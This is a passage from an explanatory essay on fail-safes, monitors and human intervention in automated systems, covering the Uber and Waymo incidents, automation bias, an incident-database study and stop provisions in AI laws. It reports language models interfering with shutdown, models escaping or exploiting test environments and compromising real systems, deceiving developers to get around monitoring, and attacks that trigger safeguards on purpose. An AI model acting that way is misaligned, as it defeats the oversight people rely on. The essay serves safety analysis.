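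Uber had reasons to worry about unnecessary braking, since a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. Smart Cities Dive reports that Uber's cars were in 37 crashes while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018, and were the striking vehicle in only two. The mistake was to use the same delay regardless of how much time was left. Waiting a second to confirm an alarm would have been reasonable six seconds before impact, but with 1.2 seconds left, the delay used up nearly all the time in which braking could help.

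After the crash, Uber removed the delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on while its own software was driving. Fortune reports that the company told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. From that distance, the car could have stopped with about a third of the force of hard braking. This is Uber's own account of a crash its engineers had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar situation. But it shows why early detection helps with false alarms as well as missed failures. A car that detects a possible danger early can brake gently, which does little harm if the alarm is false.

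The United Nations regulation on automated cars also treats emergency braking as separate from the automation.

### Provoking a fallback

An outsider can also cause a false alarm on purpose to put a system out of service. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Stopping was reasonable, because a car with an unexplained object on its bonnet may have hit something. The protesters could do this without breaking into any software, because they only had to create a situation in which the car was supposed to stop.

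Many online accounts have a similar weakness. If a website locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows the user name can lock the owner out. Someone could exploit a language model's safeguards in the same way, by adding text to a shared document that makes a classifier block every request to summarise it.

The base-rate calculation doesn't apply to alarms that an attacker provokes, because the attacker chooses when they happen. A company that can cope with one stopped taxi a day may not cope with fifty on the same evening, especially if they block an ambulance's route. The average false-alarm rate from ordinary driving can't be used to estimate this risk.

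An attacker may also be able to cause missed failures. If the monitor is a learned model, small changes to its input can make it miss a failure or raise a false alarm. The National Academies report that on RobustBench, an established test of image-recognition models under attack, researchers haven't raised accuracy much above 70 percent.

It is safer to keep the stop and make recovery quicker than to make the system ignore whatever the attackers use, because a taxi that ignores objects on its bonnet may also ignore a person. For example, a remote operator could look through the cameras, confirm that the object is a cone and send someone to remove it. Similarly, the website can slow down repeated password attempts instead of locking the account, so that the owner has to wait a minute rather than make a phone call.

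### Independent monitors and graded responses

A second monitor can reduce false alarms, missed failures or, to some extent, both, depending on how the designer combines it with the first. Suppose two monitors each detect 95 percent of failures and raise false alarms on 1 percent of other decisions, and their mistakes are independent. If the fallback starts only when both raise an alarm, a million decisions that include 100 failures produce about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly half are real. But the system misses about 10 failures, twice as many as a single monitor would. If either monitor can start the fallback, almost no failures get through, but false alarms nearly double, to about 19,900.

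The second monitor should work in a different way from the first, because two copies of the same monitor would share too many mistakes. An ultrasonic sensor, which measures echoes, can detect the sheet of clear plastic that a camera and a lidar both miss, though it has a short range and may miss soft materials that absorb sound.

Designers can also make the response depend on how strong the evidence is. When the first monitor raises an alarm, the warehouse robot could slow from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second and stop only if the second monitor also raises one. At a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, this cuts its stopping distance from 1.1 metres to about 13 centimetres. A false alarm from the first monitor then delays the robot by a few seconds. If the failure is real, the robot is already moving slowly when the second monitor detects it, and any collision will be gentler even if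 that monitor misses it.

The National Academies recommend that cars give a very large margin of safety to an unfamiliar object that looks capable of moving. The car doesn't need to identify the object to do this. A language model can do something similar by giving its best answer and warning that it may be wrong, but the warning is useful only if it doesn't appear on every answer.

Graded responses need enough time for the first step to work, so they are better suited to a car that detects an object 100 metres away than to one that detects it at 20 metres. They also depend on at least one monitor detecting a possible problem.

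### Testing for misses and false trips

Engineers can count missed failures by injecting faults, such as covering a camera, tilting it, delaying its pictures or feeding the software a wrong distance. To measure false trips, they also have to run the system for a long time with nothing wrong, because a monitor that stops the robot at every injected fault might be stopping it all the time.

Measuring a monitor's miss rate and false-trip rate takes many trials. If the monitor catches all n injected failures, engineers can be 95 percent confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/n. They therefore need about 300 injected failures without a miss to show that the miss rate is below 1 percent, and about 30,000 normal trials without a trip to show that the false-trip rate is below 1 in 10,000. These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use, so covering the same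 camera 300 times would show very little.

The National Academies recommend that a separate team collect the test data, using its own requirements, because people who overlooked clear plastic in training will probably overlook it again in testing. To check whether a model relies on the background, such as the snow behind the bears, engineers can change the background and see whether the answer changes. For novelty detectors, they can vary the number of unfamiliar objects used in training, measure how the error rate falls, and extrapolate.

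Waiting for rare failures to occur at random is inefficient, so researchers also search for them. Dietterich describes a method by Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, who used it to test a system that detects runways. In a simulation, only 0.6 percent of randomly chosen situations caused a failure. The method concentrated on situations that were likely to occur, poorly understood or close to known failures, and 57.2 percent of the situations it chose caused a failure.

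The system's estimated failure rate in normal operation was 0.58 percent, far below the 57 percent in the search and close to the result from random sampling. To get this estimate, the researchers weighted each failure by its probability in normal operation divided by its probability of being chosen in the search. If the search made a certain foggy approach 100 times as common as it really is, a failure there counted as a hundredth of a failure. Engineers could use the same method to look for situations in which a model fails and its monitor doesn't raise an alarm, but the weights will be accurate only if the engineers' model of normal operation is.

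Another program, AdvSim, takes recorded traffic and changes how other vehicles move until the driving software causes a collision. According to Dietterich, this increased collisions by 376 percent. After engineers retrained the software on the altered scenes, collisions still occurred in 17.7 percent of cases. That rate is much higher than in normal driving because AdvSim searches for scenes that cause collisions, but it shows that one round of finding and fixing failures is not enough. Retraining can also change which errors the model makes, so engineers have to test the monitor again each time.

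Once the system is in use, near misses can reveal failures that caused no harm. Some are easy to record, such as a car braking sharply or passing too close to a cyclist. Dietterich describes one that is harder to detect, in which a car must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians and a pedestrian who sees it coming jumps out of the way. The car's log shows that it kept its distance, so its monitor records no problem. To detect the near miss, the software would have to estimate where the pedestrian would have been without the jump, which Dietterich proposes as a topic for a doctoral thesis.

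## When operators cannot step in effectively

When a monitor misses a failure, an operator has to find the problem without an alarm. Relying on the operator makes sense only if they notice the problem, understand it, have time to act and can get a command through to the system. Researchers have tested these assumptions in hospitals, cars and offices and found that each is often false.

### Trusting a wrong answer

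People often follow a computer's advice when their own judgement would have been better, which psychologists call automation bias. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy at every level of experience. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were about 80 and 20 percent.

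An explanation from the system doesn't necessarily help. In another experiment that EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in short case histories. They chose less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with labels suggested by an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Designers can act on the first finding by making suggestions as easy to reject as to accept.

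Automation bias seems weaker when people know the job and care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. But the radiologists were also experts, so expertise does not fully protect against the bias.

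These experiments mostly test what people do with bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), for example, compared people at the US military academy with the general public. Participants identified something, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong answer was 9.0 percent in one group and 3.9 percent in the other. But the experiment couldn't measure how often people fail to act when the system gives no prompt, which is the situation an operator faces when the system misses a failure.

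### Watching and taking over

An operator who waits for a rare problem gradually becomes less likely to notice it. In experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported each time it made a double step. They missed about one in six double steps in the first half hour and about one in four after that. Someone who supervises a reliable AI system may wait weeks for a problem to appear. Attention can also lapse in less than half an hour, as the Uber safety driver's did before the crash in Tempe.

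Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which EDPS quotes at length, explains why better automation doesn't solve this. Designers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Bainbridge called this checking an impossible task when the machine decides too quickly or uses too much data for anyone to follow, because the operator can then judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

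Even a driver who responds to a request may need a long time to take over. In a 2017 study, Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator. The simulated car drove itself at about 70 miles per hour and sometimes asked the driver to take control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. Most would have managed within the 10 seconds that the United Nations regulation normally allows before an automated car begins to stop, but the slowest would have travelled about 800 metres before taking over. People usually react faster when the danger is obvious, but they then have less time to work out what the other cars are doing.

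### Authority on paper

Governments often require a person to oversee an algorithm without checking whether anyone can. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that an official be able to override the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies give agencies false confidence in faulty algorithms. They also make it easier for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

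Green's alternative sensibly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the plan before the agency could adopt it. Green's criticism applies less to emergency stops, because someone who can't tell whether a risk score is fair may still recognise that a robot is about to hit a shelf.

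An operator can also have the authority to intervene but have good reasons not to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

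Some operators may not want to intervene. In experiments run by the European Commission's research centre, 1,400 professionals made decisions about hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An operator with these priorities could see and understand a problem, have plenty of time to act, and still let the harm happen.

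Even a simple stop button may go unused. Perez recounts how Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked button beside them, although two briefly tried to pull him free. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, but McCluskey died ten days later. Every rider was allowed to press the button, but it was nobody's job. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations must explicitly assign oversight to specific people and train them for it.

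### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately code the other 1,400 for whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system and what could have stopped it. Perez resolved differences between the two sets of codes with a procedure fixed in advance and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213.

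Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these cases, or about 80 percent. In the other 241, the stop usually came from an institution. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58 and courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system, the nearest equivalent of a robot's protective stop, ended only 32.

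It isn't always clear what counts as a stop. Uber's decision to suspend its self-driving tests after the Tempe crash counts as one, even though Elaine Herzberg was already dead, but a shopping mall's decision to take its security robots out of service doesn't count, although it came days after one hit a small child.

Perez's most useful question for judging intervenability is what was missing when a system was not stopped. In 340 of the 972 such incidents, someone could have stopped the system with existing means but didn't. In the other 632, stopping it was possible in principle, but either the legal authority or the technology was missing. The proportions depended heavily on the type of harm.

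| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, illustrates the first gap. It would have been easy to stop using it, but neither the courts that heard challenges to it nor anyone else ordered a halt. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 illustrates the second. The car's cameras didn't distinguish a white lorry from the bright sky, and the technology to detect such a hazard and stop in time did not yet exist. The physical category also includes chatbots and similar systems, which were involved in 18 of its 51 technical gaps, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

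The coding is less certain than these exact counts suggest. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Perez deliberately chose 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, checked them, and changed the coding of 5.

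The split between authority and technology is the weakest part. There is no measure of how well the models agreed on it. The coding rules also count deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, even though, according to the same rules, no reliable technology exists to screen such content in advance. Readers who consider the missing technology the main obstacle would move many informational cases to the technical column.

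The database also mostly records things that went wrong. If a supervisor stops a robot before it hits anyone, the incident rarely makes the news, so the 80 percent figure doesn't measure how often operators fail. It does show that many harmful systems keep running after people could have stopped them.

### Problems that nobody sees

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, where it was marked as spam. According to press reports in October, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. Anthropic could have switched the model off at any time, but this did not help while nobody knew what it had done.

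More serious incidents that year went unnoticed for longer. Three of Anthropic's models compromised the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem with its own models, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It had taken about three months to notice the earliest incidents, which it dates to April.

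Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. At five minutes each, a person would need 11,750 hours to review them, or about six years of full-time work. Observation at this scale therefore depends on automated monitors, which can also miss failures and raise false alarms.

Sometimes an outsider notices the problem before the operator does. Perez reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

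### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights across the city. Their operator, Waymo, described what happened in a public post, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and in a filing with the state's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026).

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and can usually cross by itself. Sometimes it sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go and waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars. The checks had worked in smaller outages, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a larger one.

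The first signals went dark around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, and the assistants took longer to answer. Some cars waited at junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sent the cars to park or return to their depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, though Waymo points out that some of these had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. The car eventually drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of the stops, and someone had to retrieve it in the remaining cases.

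A modest increase in requests can cause long delays. Suppose ten assistants cover the cars in an area and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 20 a minute. They can keep up with 18 requests a minute, but at 25 the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue waits seven and a half minutes for help. The waiting cars also block other cars, which may then need help.

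These figures are invented, but Waymo did staff its remote assistance on the assumption that cars would rarely need help at the same time. In February 2026, it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). That can be plenty when the cars' problems are unrelated.

Waymo's hotline for emergency services was also overloaded. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 31 calls to it from the city's emergency dispatchers, totaling more than two and a half hours. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked firefighters on their way to a fire. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars themselves, while the city had records of at least four.

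Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed and called the outage an "operational management failure". Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable default for one car at one dark junction, but it works badly when hundreds of cars depend on the same small group of people. Some of the stopped taxis were blocking one another, so assistants might have had to move them in a particular order. Smith notes that this may be difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

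### Common-cause failure

In San Francisco, the common cause was the power cut. It put out the traffic lights, which led the cars to send more requests for help than staff could handle. The power cut also affected Waymo's buildings, so the company had already started calling some cars back at about 3 p.m.

Suppose a fallback misses 5 percent of dangerous failures and an operator misses 10 percent. If their misses are independent, both miss

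0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

or 0.5 percent of failures. Now suppose there is also a 2 percent chance that a shared cause disables both. The formula for two safeguards that share a power supply then gives

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005 ≈ 0.025

or about 2.5 percent, which is five times as much. Halving the operator's miss rate would lower this only to about 2.2 percent, while halving the chance of the shared cause would lower it to about 1.5 percent. A company in this position should therefore look for shared causes before it pays for more training.

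The shared cause can be mundane. If the operator's screen shows only what the monitor detects, the operator will also miss any failure that the monitor misses. An operator who takes the lack of an alert as proof that everything is fine has the same problem, even with a better screen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in Skitka and colleagues' 1999 study of flight tasks, people cross-checked less when automation was present.

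The chance of a shared cause is hard to estimate because large outages are rare, but smaller incidents can give a warning. On 8 June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. According to SFMTA, Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

### Systems that learn from interruptions

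A system that learns while it works may learn to avoid the operator. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), a paper on reinforcement learning, in which a program discovers by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In a simplified version of their example, a robot can earn a reward of 6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse or 10 for unloading a lorry outside. Because it often rains, a supervisor stops the robot on half of its trips outside, and it then earns nothing.

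The supervisor only wants to keep the robot dry and would like it to keep unloading lorries in good weather. Whether it does depends on how it learns. Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep an estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the last action towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

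where r is the reward just received and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose that going through the door earns nothing in itself and that there is no discount. On half of the trips, the next action actually taken is to stop, which is worth 0. Sarsa therefore values going outside at

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

Interruptions lower the robot's estimate of the value of going outside to less than 6, the value of staying inside, so it learns to stay inside even when the sun is shining. A Q-learning robot would still value going outside at 10, because it bases its estimate on the best next action, unloading the lorry, whether or not the supervisor allows it this time.

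Orseau and Armstrong proved that, under certain conditions, Q-learning still learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. Sarsa doesn't, unless it is changed slightly to update using the action the robot would have chosen if nobody had interrupted. The robot also has to complete enough trips to learn what unloading is worth, and the interruption has to temporarily replace the robot's own choice of action. If the supervisor instead picks the robot up and carries it inside, Q-learning will treat this as something that happens to robots outdoors and lower its estimate too.

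The proof for these two methods covers learners that face a limited number of situations and encounter each one repeatedly. It doesn't automatically apply to an AI agent built on a language model, which can read about a planned shutdown and reason about it in advance. In some tests, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

Real incidents of this kind are still rare. Perez counts two cases of a system resisting a stop among the 1,213. In 2022, a Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is clear evidence that a system was trying to protect itself, but a car that moves when its operator needs it to stay stopped is a problem whatever the cause.

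### Making interventions more reliable

One remedy is to put the stopping mechanism outside the model, so that it works without the model's cooperation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it detects such an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so the operator doesn't have to react faster than the agent.

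This fail-safe calls an operator, but it still has the main weakness of a fail-safe, because the classifier has to recognise the attempt. How well the test environment is isolated also matters. Anthropic's automated monitors found several mistakes in how staff had set up such environments. Models had made use of these mistakes, though none of these cases compromised an outside system.

The obvious remedy for Waymo's problem is more staff during a surge. With 25 requests a minute and 30 seconds for each, the area with ten assistants would need 13. The extra three must be competent and available within minutes. All seven companies that answered US Senator Markey's questions claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but his office (2026) points to a federal investigation of a Waymo incident that casts doubt on this.

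A company can also reduce the number of requests. Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout so that its cars request confirmation less often, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an internal alert. If the cars sent half as many requests, the ten assistants could handle them easily. But the cars would also cross more dark junctions without a human check, so this is an improvement only if the cars' own decisions are good enough.

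Outsiders can't easily tell whether these changes are enough. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many staff it had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies told the senator how often their assistants intervene. Without that figure, outsiders can't work out how many requests a blackout would add to the normal load.

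Drills can reveal some of these weaknesses before an emergency does. SFMTA wants companies to write emergency plans and update them as their fleets grow. It also wants them to test the plans with the city in tabletop exercises, and on the road if the city asks. A useful drill would overload several parts of the system at once, for instance by sending hundreds of simulated requests to the remote assistants while dispatchers call the hotline. Testing the assistants and the hotline on separate days would miss failures that occur when one emergency overloads both.

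Drills also help with fading vigilance. Airport security software sometimes inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. A bank could do the same by adding deliberately wrong decisions to the ones its employees review. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the bank can roughly estimate that people miss 40 percent of such errors. The bank can hold back the planted decisions so that no customer receives one.

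## What laws and standards require

Uber's engineers could choose to delay emergency braking by a second, and Waymo could choose how many remote assistants to employ. Laws and standards can take away some of these choices. The European Union, for example, will require that people be able to stop certain AI systems, but it leaves automatic fallbacks optional.

### Articles 14, 15 and 26 of the EU AI Act

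The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies many of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. It distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a loan model to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

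Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's online copy of the current wording, *Article 14*. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the bank's overseers must be able to understand the model's limits, reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

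Like a machine's emergency stop, this provision combines intervention with part of a fail-safe. It doesn't require the other part, a monitor, so a system could comply even if it keeps running until someone presses the button. Perez notes that the Act doesn't define a safe state. For a loan model, it could mean holding every decision letter or passing every application to staff, which would affect applicants differently.

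Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which may include "backup or fail-safe plans", so a fail-safe is one option rather than a requirement. Recital 75, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that lets the system safely interrupt its own operation when certain anomalies occur or when it operates outside set limits.

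The article also groups backups with fail-safes, although the two can have opposite effects. In a power cut, for example, a backup battery keeps an electric lock shut, while a fail-safe lock opens.

Article 26(5) applies to the deployer. Suppose the bank notices that its model is rejecting good applicants from one district. If the bank has reason to think that using the model as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use of the model. Here the organisation intervenes, which may take days of meetings.

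Perez points out that the provider writes the instructions, and that the article gives the deployer no independent way to find risks. The duty also covers only the bank's own use, so another bank with the same model can keep using it until it has its own reason to stop.

### The overseer as the fail-safe

The legal scholar Melanie Fink interprets Article 14 as making the human overseer the fail-safe. The wording gives this some support. Oversight is meant particularly for risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements, including resilience under Article 15, so the overseer is the last safeguard.

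In the engineering sense, a person who has to press a button is not a fail-safe, because the system carries on if that person is busy, asleep or convinced by a wrong answer. Article 14 partly addresses this by requiring the provider to enable overseers to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a computer's output. But it sets no test of whether overseers resist that tendency, such as the share of planted errors a reviewer must catch. Green's criticism of oversight that exists mainly on paper is relevant, although the word "effectively" in Article 14 gives a regulator something to enforce.

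Article 14(5) comes closer to a fail-safe default. It covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so an unchecked match leads to no action. If each person accepts 20 percent of wrong matches and their mistakes are independent, only 4 percent get through. More will get through if both people are looking at the same blurred photograph. The rule has a large exception, because EU or national law can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum where that law treats two checks as disproportionate.

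### When the duties apply

The requirements for a stop button and for resilience, and the deployer's duty to suspend use, do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, postponed all three without changing their wording. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, including recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

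The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The EU said it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates are fixed and don't depend on whether the standards are ready.

Many older systems will be exempt, because the Act covers a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using a loan model from 2026 for years without adding a stop procedure. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

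The amendments also moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the Act does not apply directly. Cars and aircraft were already on that list. Warehouse robots, driverless taxis and airliners will get their rules from the laws for their own sectors. For machinery, the Commission must write new AI requirements that reflect Articles 14 and 15, among others, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

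These requirements do not have to reflect Article 26. A robot with a high-risk AI component will probably need something like the Act's stop button, but the AI rules may not require the warehouse operator to take a suspect robot out of service. Workplace safety law may still require it.

### Seven laws with binding stops

Perez surveyed 40 AI laws, standards and company policies and found that only seven contain binding requirements for stopping an AI system or the service a company provides with it. Perez counted provisions that let a public authority order a stop, oblige a company to carry one out, or require the company to build in a way to stop the system or service.

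| Law | Who can or must act | Main trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Overseers, deployers, providers and authorities | A suspected risk or a breach | The system, its use or its sale |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Companies and users, at a government agency's request | Imminent harm to life or body | The system |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident | The system or its sale |
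| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister | A breach of safety duties | The operator's service |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers and regulators | Illegal content or uncorrected violations | The content or the service |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers and regulators | A major security threat or uncorrected violations | The service |
| California, AI Transparency Act | The company that licenses out the system | A customer disables the labelling of AI content | That customer's use |

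These provisions all require a person or an organisation to act, so they concern intervention rather than fail-safe design. Only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a running system. Under the California law, the company has 96 hours to revoke the customer's licence, and everyone else can keep using the system.

The proportion of seven in 40 depends on how Perez counted. The 40 include 13 American state laws on companion chatbots, which require operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services but not to end the conversation. Counting these laws as one entry would make the proportion seven in 28. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving. Texas, for instance, can suspend the authorisation of an automated vehicle that isn't in a safe condition. The law on stopping a driverless taxi is therefore more developed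 than the survey suggests, but there is still a gap in the law for chatbots and agents.

Since 2020, Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has allowed the head of any central government agency to ask a company to activate an emergency shutdown if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to.

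However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build in the shutdown function, so an agency could make a valid shutdown request that a company cannot carry out. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government with no dedicated organisation behind it. South Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, mentions the emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into implementing it.

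### Who may order a stop, on what evidence and for how long

Perez mainly criticizes the laws for not fitting AI agents, whose work is spread across several companies. An agent can be halted at six or more places: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Stopping the model doesn't recall a payment the agent has already requested, and cutting the power may destroy the records of what happened. None of the laws in force covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, and none coordinates a halt at several places.

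Those with the authority to stop an AI system may lack the means to do it. No public authority can use the stop button that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires. European authorities can order a company to withdraw or disable a high-risk system, but they must normally first give the company up to 15 working days to correct the problem.

Most of the laws either let the company judge whether there is enough evidence for a stop or depend on an authority having already found a breach. According to Perez, only South Korea's emergency shutdown and a temporary Vietnamese rule for older systems have a risk trigger that does not depend on the company. The Vietnamese rule lets the state authority halt a system that it considers likely to cause serious harm. California and New York require developers to report certain serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around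 monitoring, but neither state lets the office that receives the reports stop the model.

No law in the survey specifies who may authorise a system's return to service, or what evidence they need. Anthropic trained a new classifier before restoring Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in stages, but it had no statutory procedure to follow. The rules for emergency stops on machines are clearer because they require a deliberate reset.

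Perez proposes that emergency orders should give reasons, set conditions for resuming, and expire after a short period unless the agency shows again that they are necessary. Expiry protects companies from orders that officials have forgotten. But if the agency misses the deadline, a dangerous system could restart unless the conditions for resuming still apply after the order ends.

Two American bills go further than any law in force. California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a proportionate intervention after a defined incident, from suspending one pattern of use to shutting the system down. It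 would also require the developer to preserve the model and its operating data. Neither bill sets an order in which to apply the different measures.

Another proposal would make the stop automatic. Perez describes research on AI chips that work only while the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews their authorisation. Like a dead man's switch, this would stop a data centre's chips if nobody acted, so hesitation by officials would not prevent a shutdown. But a late renewal could shut down a hospital's diagnostic system as easily as a dangerous agent.

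### Voluntary guidance and unfinished standards

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, for developers and auditors. It treats "autonomy and control" and "safety and security" as separate dimensions of trustworthiness. For each risk, the developer analyses what could go wrong, sets criteria and documents the measures taken, and an auditor can then assess the result.

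The catalogue includes requirements for a stop function and a warning that inactivity can itself be a threat. The warning is a useful addition to the EU's wording because it makes the developer consider what happens after the stop. For a system that pays benefits, an auditor would ask how recipients will get their money while the system is halted.

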